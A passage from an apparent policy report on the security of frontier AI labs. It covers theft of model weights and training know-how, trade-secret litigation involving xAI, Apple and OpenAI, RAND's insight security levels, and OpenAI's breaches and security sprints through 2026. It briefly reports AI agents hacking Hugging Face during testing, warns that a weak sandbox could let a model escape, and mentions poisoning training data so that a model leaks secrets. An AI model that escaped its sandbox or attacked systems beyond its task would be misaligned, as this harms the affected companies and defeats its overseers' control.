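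Chip and data-centre designs could have helped Zhisuan build the machines on which others train and run models, but would not have given it a model to run. A thief who has only a model's weights may lack such machines. How much the designs would have helped is unknown, because nobody showed publicly that Zhisuan built anything from them.

### Why one conviction cannot give a rate

A theft leads to a conviction only if the company notices it and reports it to the authorities, and prosecutors then bring a case and win. If each of these three steps has a 50 percent chance once the one before has happened, one theft in eight ends in a conviction. If companies notice 5 percent of thefts and report 40 percent of those, and prosecutors win half of the reported cases, one in a hundred does. A single conviction is about equally consistent with eight thefts or a hundred, and court records contain nothing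 about the thefts that nobody noticed.

The known cases are probably not typical either, because more careful thieves are less likely to end up in court. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge as calling Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Ding made another upload after seven months without one, and he promoted his company at an investor conference while still employed by Google. If he had done neither, his earlier uploads might never have been discovered.

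Prosecutors also choose which cases to bring. In April 2025 Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that they would not have charged Ding if the case had involved a country other than China, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. If he was right, criminal cases understate how often people steal for companies outside China, including American ones. Employers may also prefer to dismiss someone quietly or sue, because a criminal trial draws attention to their security failures.

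The FBI searched Ding's home and seized his devices on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing. If he had left a week earlier, prosecutors could still have charged him, but he probably would not have been tried or convicted, because courts can usually try only people the police can arrest.

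## Departing staff and the knowledge they take with them

Google could reconstruct what Ding took because copying a file leaves a record, but there is no such record when an engineer moves to a rival with a training method in their head. In California, where most leading American labs have their headquarters, the old employer cannot stop that engineer from starting the new job the next day.

### Why knowledge is harder to guard than weights

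RAND followed its study of model weights with one on algorithmic insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts for it, mainly through a workshop in May 2025. These insights include network designs and ways to improve a finished model or run it more cheaply.

How hard an insight is to protect depends on its size, how many people need it for their work, where it is recorded, and whether outsiders can infer it from the product. A training system with tens of thousands of lines of code is hard to carry off, but small ideas can be just as valuable. Workshop participants pointed out that the central mechanism of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

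Insights also tend to exist in several places at once, so locking down the code protects only one of them. RAND lists 44 ways of obtaining insights, including six it added specifically for this kind of asset: former employees, drawing information out of staff in conversation, surveillance from outside the building, surveillance from inside it, reading over someone's shoulder, and tampering with training data so that a model later gives secrets away. Filming a screen can capture an idea, though it is impractical for stealing terabytes of weights. In October 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI employee with trying to record audio through a device hidden behind a television in a company conference room, Mint reported. His lawyer noted that the charge was under a recording law and did not allege theft of trade secrets.

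The experts judged the risk from former employees to be high even when the attacker is an amateur, because success depends more on lapses at the lab than on the attacker's skill. Nobody has counted how often former employees pass on lab secrets.

RAND's insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, correspond to the same five classes of attacker as its levels for weights. Each level adds measures to those that protect the weights. A lab can aim for different levels for each, such as SL4 for weights and ISL2 for insights.

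| Level | Typical measures added for insights | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Software that detects intruders on important devices; private AI systems for internal tests | Minimal |
| ISL2 | Sensitive research goes only to teams that need it; set procedures for departing staff; protection for whistleblowers | Minimal |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments with lists of authorised people; no personal devices or removable storage; monitoring for unusual behaviour | Noticeable |
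| ISL4 | Two people needed to open the most sensitive material; soundproof rooms; rules on foreign travel; review of publications | Likely to change how the lab operates |
| ISL5 | Nobody works in more than one of the top compartments; no remote work; security clearance; living quarters on site | Severe |

No measure in the table can erase what a departing employee remembers, but compartmentation can limit how much each employee knows. Suppose each person who knows a method has a 10 percent chance of leaving for a competitor within a year, independently of the others. If 50 people know the method, the chance that at least one leaves for a competitor is 1 − 0.9^50, or more than 99 percent. If only five know it, the chance is about 41 percent. The 10 percent is an assumption, and many people who leave will keep the secret, but sharing a method with fewer people still lowers the risk.

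RAND's experts agreed that compartmentation is the foundation but disagreed about how far to take it. Those from ordinary cybersecurity questioned whether measures such as soundproofing were worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence world thought them essential against states. Few disputed that the highest levels would be expensive. AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different fields, and a lab at ISL5 would stop its best-informed people from doing so. Compartments can also leak through the lab's own AI tools, since a coding assistant with access to the whole codebase may expose one team's secrets to another.

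### xAI's cases against Xuechen Li and OpenAI

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has tried to use the courts to protect this kind of knowledge. Xuechen Li, one of its engineers, accepted an offer from OpenAI in the summer of 2025 and allegedly copied source code and other confidential material at around the same time. xAI's *Complaint* (2025), which the company filed on 28 August, accused him of breaking his confidentiality agreement, misappropriating trade secrets, violating California's law on computer access, and fraud.

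Five days later Judge Rita Lin granted a temporary restraining order, an emergency measure that is not a finding that Li stole anything. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) required Li to surrender his devices and accounts for up to 14 days so that examiners could find and delete xAI's information. Until xAI confirmed the deletion, it also barred him from any role in generative AI at OpenAI or another competitor, and from discussing generative AI with their staff. Li could object to handing over material on the ground that it might incriminate him.

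OpenAI then withdrew its offer, so xAI kept Li from joining a rival, but only because it could point to files. Once xAI had confirmed that the files were gone, this part of the order would no longer have stopped Li from joining a competitor with everything he remembered.

xAI also sued OpenAI, arguing that its rival had induced employees to steal. Eight had left for OpenAI at around the same time, and two of them, Li and Jimmy Fraiture, had allegedly taken files. In February 2026 Lin dismissed the complaint but let xAI amend it. According to Mondaq's *XAI V. OpenAI* (2026), she found that it described what the employees had done before they joined OpenAI and nothing that OpenAI had done. The restraining order worked against xAI here, because Li never started at OpenAI and the court had no basis for inferring that OpenAI had used anything he took. xAI asked for six months to look for more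 evidence. Lin refused, on the ground that a company should investigate before it sues, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) reported.

By the end the case had narrowed to one event, a presentation Li gave to OpenAI while it was recruiting him. xAI alleged that he had revealed how it trained its Grok 4 model after the initial training run, and had shown or read out a slide marked "confidential". Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later* (2026) explains why this failed. The word on the slide could have referred to Li's duty to OpenAI to keep the recruitment process private, so it did not show that OpenAI knew it was hearing xAI's secrets. Even if Li did reveal secrets, xAI alleged only that OpenAI received them, and under the federal statute a company is liable only if it takes active steps to acquire a secret, or discloses or uses it. Lin dismissed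 the case for good on 15 June.

xAI gave notice of appeal on 13 July, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), and the appeal appears to be still pending. OpenAI has asked the court to make xAI pay about $1.04 million in legal fees for a claim that it says xAI brought in bad faith. The dismissal did not decide xAI's separate claims against Li.

The reasoning about the presentation should worry a lab that has paused a model. A job talk can easily convey a compact insight, and if the ruling stands, a company does not break federal law just by listening to one. The company could still be liable for using the secret, but the old employer would have to plead facts suggesting such use before it could demand internal documents. A stolen manufacturing process may be visible in the finished product, but a stolen training method is hard to detect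 because only the new employer can inspect how its model was built.

### What an employee may take

Trade secret law covers memorised information as well as files, so an engineer who memorises an unpublished training recipe may not give it to a new employer. The law does not protect general skill, such as knowing how to diagnose a failing training run. In practice, it is mostly enforced against people who take files, because downloads leave evidence. Much of a senior researcher's knowledge is also hard to classify. Someone who has watched an approach fail at one lab will avoid it at the next, which might save months of work, and a court would have to decide whether that knowledge was general experience or a trade secret.

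California courts tend to side with departing employees. In *Hooked Media Group v. Apple* (2020), which Apple won as the new employer, the court reasoned that punishing people for using their own knowledge would in effect impose a non-compete agreement on them after the fact. *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002) rejected the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, which allows courts in some other states to act against a former employee whose new job is so similar to the old one that they are bound to use the old employer's secrets.

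Non-compete agreements, which forbid staff to work for a rival for some time after leaving, are void in California. Since January 2024, according to Mondaq, workers there can sue an employer over such a clause even if they signed it in another state. A lab that pauses a model therefore cannot keep its engineers out of the field during the months when their knowledge is most valuable. It has to wait until someone misuses a secret and then prove the misuse.

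The freedom to join or start a competing lab also has advantages for safety. It lets researchers leave an employer they consider reckless without giving up their profession. Several of Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021 partly because of disagreements about how to develop AI responsibly, and a strict non-compete agreement could have kept them out of the field.

Apple's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in July 2026, has so far gone better than xAI's. It concerns consumer devices, but the legal issue is the same. Apple alleges that an engineer who had left for OpenAI kept his Apple laptop, exploited a login flaw and downloaded dozens of confidential files. It also alleges that OpenAI encouraged candidates who still worked at Apple to bring components and prototypes to what Fortune (2026) describes as "show-and-tell" sessions. OpenAI denies wrongdoing.

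At a hearing on 14 October, the judge said he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction, and OpenAI agreed not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple while the case continues. The court can enforce that promise, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple*. OpenAI must also have forensic copies made of 14 employees' devices. Hours before the hearing, OpenAI accused a former employee who had returned to Apple of sending more than a hundred confidential OpenAI files to personal accounts.

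More than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI, but Apple's lawyer told the judge in its trade secrets case against OpenAI that the problem was "a few bad apples". Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, said in Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026) that California lets a company hire hundreds of a competitor's staff, but that OpenAI has a problem if those hires took confidential documents and it is using them.

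### How fast a whole team could leave

In November 2023 OpenAI came close to losing nearly all its staff at once, which has not happened to any frontier lab. Its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on Friday the 17th. By Monday morning Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had announced that it was hiring Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, to lead a new AI research group. That day OpenAI employees published an open letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed.

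According to the letter, Microsoft had assured the staff that it had positions for all of them. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, then publicly offered jobs that matched their pay. Nobody had to take up the offer, because late on 21 November OpenAI agreed to bring Altman back with a largely new board.

The episode shows that if somebody offers to hire everyone at a lab, almost all of them can agree within about three days to leave. It is weaker evidence that they would have gone, because signing a letter is a much smaller commitment than resigning. That December, Business Insider reported, citing unnamed employees, that few of the staff wanted to work at Microsoft. Many also stood to make a lot of money from a planned sale of OpenAI shares, which the crisis had put in doubt, so they had reason to save the company and to make the threat as frightening as possible.

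Microsoft was also an unusually good place for the team to go because it ran the data centres that OpenAI used and had a licence to much of OpenAI's technology. The team might have resumed work there within weeks. A rival without those rights would have gained the people but not the weights or the code. For a lab that has paused a model, the most dangerous place for staff to go may therefore be a business partner that already has lawful access to the lab's technology.

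But the staff were reacting to the dismissal of a popular leader, not to a pause. If Altman had ordered a pause himself, the same loyalty might have helped keep them.

### Whether a pause drives staff away

Holding back a model could make staff more or less likely to leave. Researchers who want to build the most capable models may leave because they are bored or fear falling behind, while those who worry about the models may stay because the lab has taken their concerns seriously.

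In August 2026 OpenAI paused some model work over safety concerns. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported the view of Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, that even more OpenAI researchers would leave without the pause. This is an outsider's judgement, and the article gives no figures to support it. It names four people who had recently left: Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics; Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems; Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist; and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams. It doesn't give their reasons, so we can't tell whether an earlier pause would have kept them.

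Other people who left that year did explain themselves. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* describes a week in February when at least four prominent people left three labs:

- Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote of constant pressure "to set aside what matters most" and planned to study poetry.
- Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, resigned over advertising in ChatGPT and argued that the company's business would give it strong incentives to break its own rules.
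- Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, two of xAI's founders, posted friendly farewells, though Musk implied that he had pushed them out.

None of the four gave a pause as their reason for leaving. Sharma's and Hitzig's complaints suggest that commercial pressure can drive some staff to leave a lab, which fits Freedman's view. But neither said a pause would have changed their mind, and a pause would not have removed the advertising Hitzig objected to.

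Public resignations are also a poor sample of departures. Someone who leaves on principle has a reason to explain it, while an engineer who finds a pause tedious and accepts a better offer has good reason to keep quiet. Sharma left for poetry and presumably took no knowledge to a rival. The people who build the most capable models may well be among those who leave quietly for better offers, and they have the knowledge a competitor would most want.

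Employees' shares also make it harder to tell how a pause affects departures. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing stock market listings in the summer of 2026, so an employee with valuable shares might have stayed through a pause that they hated. To separate the effects, researchers would need to know how many people in each kind of job left before and after a pause, where they went, and how those figures compared with a similar lab that did not pause. No lab has published such figures. Even with them, researchers could learn little about a two-year pause from one of a few weeks, because few people change careers over a short interruption.

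### What a lab can lawfully do, and what it costs

A lab that cannot forbid people to leave can pay them to stay, usually with shares or bonuses that they receive only if they still work there on a later date. During a pause, the lab could tie some of this pay to work on the problem that caused the pause, so that engineers are not rewarded only for releasing models. California restricts contracts that make workers repay money when they leave, so a bonus paid at the end of an agreed period is safer than one the lab pays in advance and tries to recover. Retention pay works badly against a rival that can replace whatever the employee gives up, as Microsoft offered to do in 2023.

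A paid notice period, often called garden leave, keeps a departing employee on the payroll without access to new work. A few months away can make the employee's knowledge less current, although a basic training method may stay useful for years. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had used paid non-compete terms of up to a year for some staff in Britain, where courts enforce reasonable restrictions. An employer in California can offer such an arrangement, but it can't count on a court to stop someone from resigning to work elsewhere.

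Exit reviews deal with files. The lab closes the leaver's accounts, recovers every device and searches the record of what the person copied. Apple's allegation about the missing laptop shows why all three steps matter. The search has to cover the period well before the resignation, because the two former xAI engineers allegedly took material while still negotiating with OpenAI. A lab should also assume that leavers know what it will check. Apple alleges that Tan, OpenAI's hardware chief and a former Apple executive, circulated Apple's internal document on departure procedures to people who had not yet given notice.

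Compartmentation is the only one of these measures that reduces what departing staff know, but it also has the most serious drawbacks inside the lab. Researchers may repeat each other's work, and a safety team may never learn about an experiment it would have objected to. It is also harder to debate whether a pause is justified if only a dozen people are allowed to see the evidence.

Rules that stop leaks to competitors can also silence critics. Until Vox exposed the practice in May 2024, OpenAI's exit papers let it threaten departing staff with the loss of shares they had already earned if they did not promise never to disparage the company. OpenAI then dropped the terms and said it had never taken anyone's shares. RAND's fourth level includes publication review and a social media policy, and a lab could use either to suppress an article like the one in which Hitzig explained her resignation.

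Federal law gives whistleblowers limited protection. It lets workers reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. It doesn't cover telling a journalist, and it may not cover reporting a lab that goes ahead with a dangerous model, because the lab may not be breaking any law. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put whistleblower protection at ISL2, one level before formal compartments. This order is sensible because an employee who can safely raise a concern has less reason to take documents out of the building.

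## OpenAI from 2022 to 2026: warnings, break-ins and tighter controls

Some OpenAI employees were worried about the company's security before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022, according to a Reuters investigation that NDTV carried in November 2026. Reuters relied on five unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said staff had raised their concerns with senior leaders and the board, and that some came away thinking management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

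Since then, outsiders have broken into OpenAI at least twice, the company has tightened its controls several times, and the FBI has arrested one of its engineers over a hidden recorder. Court papers describe the arrest in detail, but for most of the rest, the public has only OpenAI's statements and accounts from unnamed staff.

### What the staff complained about

The employees complained mainly about access. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, or monorepo, and anyone allowed into it could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The company also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code, and on Slack, a workplace chat service. The employees argued that a foreign government could obtain sensitive information relatively easily.

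Many technology companies keep their code in a single repository so that engineers can reuse each other's work and change a shared component everywhere at once. But one stolen account or disloyal engineer then exposes most of its contents. The volume of OpenAI's code may once have deterred intruders, who would have had to work out which parts mattered, but AI agents can now search that much material quickly.

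OpenAI replied to Reuters that it holds much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the monorepo does not contain all its code, critical details of its models, or the model weights. If that is right, an intruder in the monorepo could learn a good deal about how OpenAI works but could not steal a model from it. OpenAI did not dispute that many employees could read the monorepo, and it did not say that all of its most sensitive work is kept separately. OpenAI and one of the five sources said the company had since restricted access to sensitive work, but neither gave a date.

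Three of the people also said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including sandboxes, the sealed environments in which researchers test new models. Employees often modified the tools, and the changes were not always checked for security flaws. OpenAI says it now carries out regular reviews. A weak sandbox can let a model escape as well as an intruder enter, and in July 2026 OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during testing.

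Reuters published these accounts after the arrest, when it was easy for former employees to say they were not surprised. But Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, made his criticism publicly, writing on X that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is so tense. OpenAI's spokesperson, Elana Widmann, said the company invests heavily in security because it is one of the most targeted organisations in the world. OpenAI could spend heavily on security and still choose speed whenever the two conflict.

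### The 2023 intrusion and the Aschenbrenner memo

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology, but did not reach its core AI systems. OpenAI told its staff that April but not the public, who learned of the intrusion from the New York Times in July 2024. The newspaper relied on two anonymous sources, according to *2023 OpenAI hack revealed* (Hollingworth, 2024). OpenAI did not inform law enforcement either, because its executives believed the hacker had no government ties, according to *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets*, Slashdot's summary of the New York Times report.

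Reuters later reported that the stolen details concerned GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. OpenAI answered that the hacker had seen only Slack channels open to the whole company. If Reuters is right about GPT-4, OpenAI had let every employee read details of its most advanced model, and an outsider needed only an ordinary employee's access to do the same.

OpenAI believed the hacker was a private individual, but no outside agency had the chance to check this at the time. An intelligence service that wanted to avoid attention would try to look like one.

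Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose later essays argue for locking down the labs, was working at OpenAI in 2023 when he wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", according to three people who spoke to Reuters. He feared that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology, which would in effect make OpenAI's research China's too. He shared the memo with some board members later that year, after the intrusion.

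OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in 2024, and they disagree about why. In June of that year, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the company had earlier given him a formal warning for taking the memo to the board. He said that when OpenAI dismissed him, it accused him of leaking a document he had shared with outside researchers for feedback, and told him that the memo was why he was being fired rather than warned again. According to Digital Trends, OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the New York Times that his dismissal had nothing to do with the memo.

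No public document settles the dispute. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employer could dismiss someone over a leak and still be harsher because of an earlier quarrel. Even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, the dismissal could discourage other employees from raising security concerns, because they saw a colleague lose his job within about a year of going to the board.

### The tightening of 2025

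In October 2024 OpenAI hired Dane Stuckey as chief information security officer. The following July the Financial Times reported that the company had brought in much stricter controls. Three of them bear directly on the theft of models and know-how:

- OpenAI blocked connections from its internal systems to the internet unless someone had approved them. A thief inside the network then has to find an approved route out before copying anything.
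- Staff had to scan their fingerprints to enter certain areas. At Google, a colleague could scan Linwei Ding's badge while he was in China, but Ding could not have lent anyone his finger.
- Under a practice called "tenting", employees could discuss a sensitive project only with colleagues whom the company had admitted to it. This is compartmentation by project.

The newspaper reported that OpenAI had sped up this work after January 2025, when DeepSeek released a rival model. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. None of the three controls would do much against distillation, because it uses answers that OpenAI sends to customers. They make more sense as protection against spies and disloyal staff, the threats that the staff warnings and Aschenbrenner's memo had been about.

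Tenting also depends on how the company stores its work. If colleagues outside a project aren't allowed to hear about it but can open its code, any of them who looks can learn about it anyway. OpenAI's separate repositories may have closed this gap for its most important projects, but it seems to have stayed open for the work left in the monorepo.

Also in 2025, OpenAI dismissed some members of its insider-risk team, which watches for employees who might pass model weights or other secrets to outsiders. The Information, a technology news site, reported the dismissals. OpenAI confirmed them and said it had to adapt to a wider set of threats as it grew (Zafar, *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft*). It is impossible to say whether the team became weaker without knowing how many people were dismissed or hired to replace them. Still, a company that loses people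 who know its staff and systems usually becomes somewhat less vigilant for a time.

By October 2026 OpenAI was also training employees to recognise spies, according to people familiar with the sessions cited in a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint. In one scenario, a stranger with a child befriends an OpenAI employee at a playground and asks about work. The company tells staff not to wear its logo outside the office and to wipe whiteboards clean in case someone has recruited the cleaners to spy. These measures may help honest employees avoid giving information away, but they do not address deliberate theft by staff.

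### Hacktron's break-in of July 2026

On 25 July 2026 three researchers from Hacktron AI, a security startup, took over several OpenAI employees' accounts on ChatGPT and on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and used them to reach OpenAI's monorepo, its shared code repository. They combined a flaw in the third-party software behind OpenAI's public help forum with a weakness in OpenAI's own login system. The break-in took less than 72 hours from their first look, according to The Hacker News (2026).

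To prove it, the researchers used an employee's Codex account to propose a harmless change to the code, and then stopped. They chose this method to avoid learning anything sensitive, according to Hacktron's post, which is quoted in Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026). They added that employees can also connect their accounts to Slack and email, so a real attacker might, in theory, have gone further.

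OpenAI fixed its side of the problem about 14 hours after the report, by Hacktron's account, and paid the team $6,500 on 1 September. It said the payment was for the flaw in its own system and not for "the actions against Discourse" (the maker of the forum software). Widmann told Reuters that OpenAI had thanked the researchers and taken steps to make similar attacks less likely.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools, gaining access to employee accounts*, Hacktron's researchers used Claude Opus 5, a model made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic, to write the code that exploited the forum flaw, after the older Claude Opus 4.8 had failed to. They carried out the rest of the attack themselves. They had a version of Claude with fewer restrictions, which Anthropic gives to approved security researchers, so a criminal using the ordinary version would probably have met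 more refusals. But the attack took only three people and three days, far less than the ten professionals and several months that RAND assumes a criminal group would have.

OpenAI's 2025 controls were of little use against the Hacktron team. Fingerprint scanners and a block on outbound connections protect buildings and internal networks, but the team came in through employees' accounts on services open to the internet. It reached the repository that staff had complained about. OpenAI's statement that the weights are not kept there is therefore important, but nobody outside the company has publicly confirmed it.

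### The security sprint of August 2026

In August, Thibault Sottiaux, who oversees product development at OpenAI, moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, one person told Reuters. OpenAI later said a quarter of its "product" engineers had joined a security sprint, according to the Czech article *Hackeři získávají nebezpečnou výhodu. Podle OpenAI klasické zabezpečení nestačí* (volny.centrum.cz, 2026). These probably describe the same effort, although production engineers usually keep live systems running and product engineers build features.

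OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* describes the sprint. The company declared an internal "code red", assigned more than 250 people, and gave the work priority over everything except critical business operations. It began by mapping its systems, because it could not fix services it did not know were running. AI agents then searched the code for flaws, merged duplicate reports, tried to reproduce each flaw in an isolated copy of the software, and wrote fixes. People reviewed the important changes.

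OpenAI says it closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day, and that the sprint covered more than 100 areas of its services. It also published some figures about the process:

| Measure | OpenAI's figure |
|---|---|
| Reports that duplicated another report | 37 percent |
| Findings that agents reproduced in running software | 19.5 percent |
| False alarms left after that test | 0.81 percent |
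| Repairs that engineers later had to undo | 0.53 percent |

Few repairs were undone, which suggests that the agents' fixes rarely broke anything but does not show that they closed the holes. Follow-up checks also found that some repairs engineers had accepted into the code had not yet reached all the machines running it. The 19.5 percent is also hard to interpret. A flaw that an agent cannot reproduce may be harmless, or the test may have failed to run properly, which OpenAI says happened often enough to slow the work.

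OpenAI did not publish how many serious flaws it found, how many were still open at the end, or whether any could have led an attacker towards the weights. Closing 53 issues in a day is impressive if there were 60 in total, but much less so if there were 2,000. The pace also suggests that many were quick to fix once someone made them a priority. OpenAI had a commercial interest in presenting the sprint as a success, because its account of the sprint also invites readers to use Codex and apply for its cyber security models.

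OpenAI says it undertook the sprint because its new models let it examine its systems more deeply. It does not say that the July incidents prompted the sprint. Its explanation is believable, since attackers would soon have similar models, but Hacktron had just demonstrated the danger on OpenAI's own systems.

### The arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan

The sprint dealt with software flaws, but an insider can record meetings without exploiting any. On 30 September 2026 OpenAI's security staff found a thumb-sized recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. It was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port, and prosecutors think it had been there for about two days. On 9 October the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer with permanent residency in the United States, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day. He had worked on its product team since July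 2025, according to The National's *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’* (2026).

Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, and no court has tested the evidence. According to the criminal complaint, as reported in Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026), the recorder was a small circuit board, sold online for $24, with a microphone and a memory card. Prosecutors allege that Alfozan had asked a workplace tool where OpenAI's leaders met and where they received outside partners. They also allege that someone had used a chatbot account linked to his wife to ask how to build a recorder, have it start when people spoke and encrypt its memory card.

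No camera covered the room in late September, so there was no footage of the recorder being planted. OpenAI then installed a camera, and prosecutors say it filmed Alfozan looking behind the television on 5 October. Later that day security staff found a second, similar device in a bag he had left elsewhere in the building, according to National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*.

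He faces one charge of using or trying to use an electronic device to intercept oral communications. The maximum sentence is five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. Prosecutors have not charged him with stealing trade secrets, economic espionage, or acting as an agent of a foreign government.

They did say at first, in a filing of 18 October, that the investigation might lead to "additional serious charges", as The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* reported. They also said in the filing that he had been in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who had tried several times to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia. Reuters, citing a court filing, reported that Alfozan had used an internal AI tool to find out which OpenAI executives were visiting Saudi Arabia and who was likely to meet its ministers. The next day magistrate judge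 Alex Tse refused bail because he thought Alfozan, who had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October, might flee. Alfozan's lawyer pointed out that he also had an interview for US citizenship on 6 November.

At that hearing Tse also questioned a letter from the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offering to pay any bail he set, and compared the offer to a blank cheque, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The letter shows that the Saudi government wanted the engineer out of jail, but not that he worked for it. Governments often help citizens arrested abroad, though rarely with an offer that has no upper limit.

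By November the government had changed its position. Prosecutors told the court they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had spied, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. On 24 November Tse granted bail of $1 million, with an ankle monitor and a curfew, and said there was "no spy story" before him. But at the same hearing a prosecutor said investigators had recovered 540 recordings from one of Alfozan's devices, dozens of them allegedly of OpenAI meetings, and had found trade-secret material on his computer. Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’* reports both statements.

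They conflict less than they seem to, because an engineer may have trade secrets on a computer for work, so finding them there does not prove theft. Espionage is even harder to prove, as the Ding case had shown three months earlier. Alfozan's lawyer David Rizk said that most, if not all, of the government's concerns would prove unfounded.

In December prosecutors asked a judge to return Alfozan to custody because of his extensive ties to Saudi Arabia, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026). This was the latest public step in the case. His trial was due to begin on 20 January 2027, but the defence planned to ask for a delay.

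OpenAI said in October that it had "no indications" that the employee had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data. It did not mention conversations, which are what a recorder captures, and it made the statement before prosecutors described the recordings and the material on his computer. OpenAI used the room for leadership meetings and briefings with government officials.

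OpenAI found the recorder within about two days, whereas Google took 19 months to discover Ding's first upload. OpenAI says it used AI to identify who had planted the recorder. But if prosecutors are right about the 540 recordings, OpenAI may have missed earlier recording. OpenAI recovered no files from the memory card from the conference room, so the recordings probably came from another device, unless investigators later decrypted the card.

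The case also exposes two weak points in the company's rules. First, only executives and their assistants could book the room, and Alfozan had no permission to enter it, but these restrictions did not keep out whoever planted the recorder. His alleged visit on 5 October is weaker evidence of this problem, because security staff were watching the room by then and may have let him in on purpose. Second, if any employee can use an internal AI tool to find out where executives are travelling and whom they will meet, the tool undoes part of what tenting is supposed to achieve.

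### The sprint announced in November

On 2 November 2026, after Reuters asked for comment on its investigation, OpenAI announced that it was preparing another security sprint. This time it will bring in outside researchers from Cathedral Systems, a startup, who will use OpenAI's models to attack the company's systems alongside OpenAI's own teams. In late October, Cathedral said it had hacked into Anthropic and read internal Slack channels.

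OpenAI also raised its rewards for reporting security flaws. It now pays up to $30,000 for a critical flaw in ChatGPT, Codex or its developer platform, and up to $172,000, including bonuses, for an exceptional finding. In one of its worked examples, it would pay $51,577 for a flaw that lets an attacker take over an account with a single click. That is about eight times what Hacktron received for finding a way into several employees' accounts, although the two flaws are not identical.

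A higher reward gives honest researchers more reason to spend weeks examining OpenAI's systems, but it is unlikely to match what a state would pay. If Aschenbrenner is even roughly right that a foreign lab might offer an employee $100 million for the most important secrets, a $172,000 bounty will mainly attract people who would not have sold them anyway. OpenAI has published no results from the new sprint.

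### Which changes came before an incident and which came after

The table sets OpenAI's main changes beside the events that preceded them.

| Change | Date | What had happened shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| New chief information security officer | October 2024 | The 2023 intrusion became public in July 2024 |
| Outbound connections blocked, fingerprint checks, tenting | Reported July 2025 | No publicly known break-in since 2023; DeepSeek's rival model appeared in January 2025 |
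| Training against spies | Before October 2026 | No known trigger; it came before the arrest |
| Engineers moved to security; first sprint | August 2026 | The Hugging Face and Hacktron incidents in July |
| Camera in the executive conference room | Early October 2026 | Discovery of the recorder on 30 September |
| Second sprint and higher bounties | November 2026 | Hacktron's break-in, the arrest and Reuters' questions |

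OpenAI's tighter controls in 2025 are the best evidence that it acts before a theft. They came two years after the only break-in publicly known at the time, and they included expensive measures that staff would notice every day. The spy training also came before the arrest. All three changes made between August and November 2026 followed an incident by days or weeks, though only the camera was a direct response to one.

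The order of events cannot prove what caused a change. Large security projects take months to plan, so OpenAI may have been preparing the August sprint before Hacktron got in. Incidents were also so frequent in the second half of 2026 that almost any change would have followed one. The public record is also incomplete. OpenAI kept the 2023 intrusion quiet for more than a year, and a table like this one leaves out thefts that a company prevented with measures it never announced.

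The monorepo is easier to judge because employees identified the problem in advance. Before ChatGPT came out, they were objecting to how widely people could read OpenAI's code. More than three and a half years later, Hacktron used ordinary employees' accounts to get into the monorepo.

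## Anthropic's published security commitments and what it says it has met

Outsiders learn about OpenAI's security mostly from incidents and unnamed staff. With Anthropic, they can also compare the company's actions with its commitments, because it has published a Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023. Under the policy, the more harm a model could do, the higher the AI Safety Level (ASL) at which Anthropic protects it against misuse by customers and theft of the weights. Anthropic defines these levels itself, and ASL-3 is not the same as RAND's SL3.

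### Whom ASL-3 should stop

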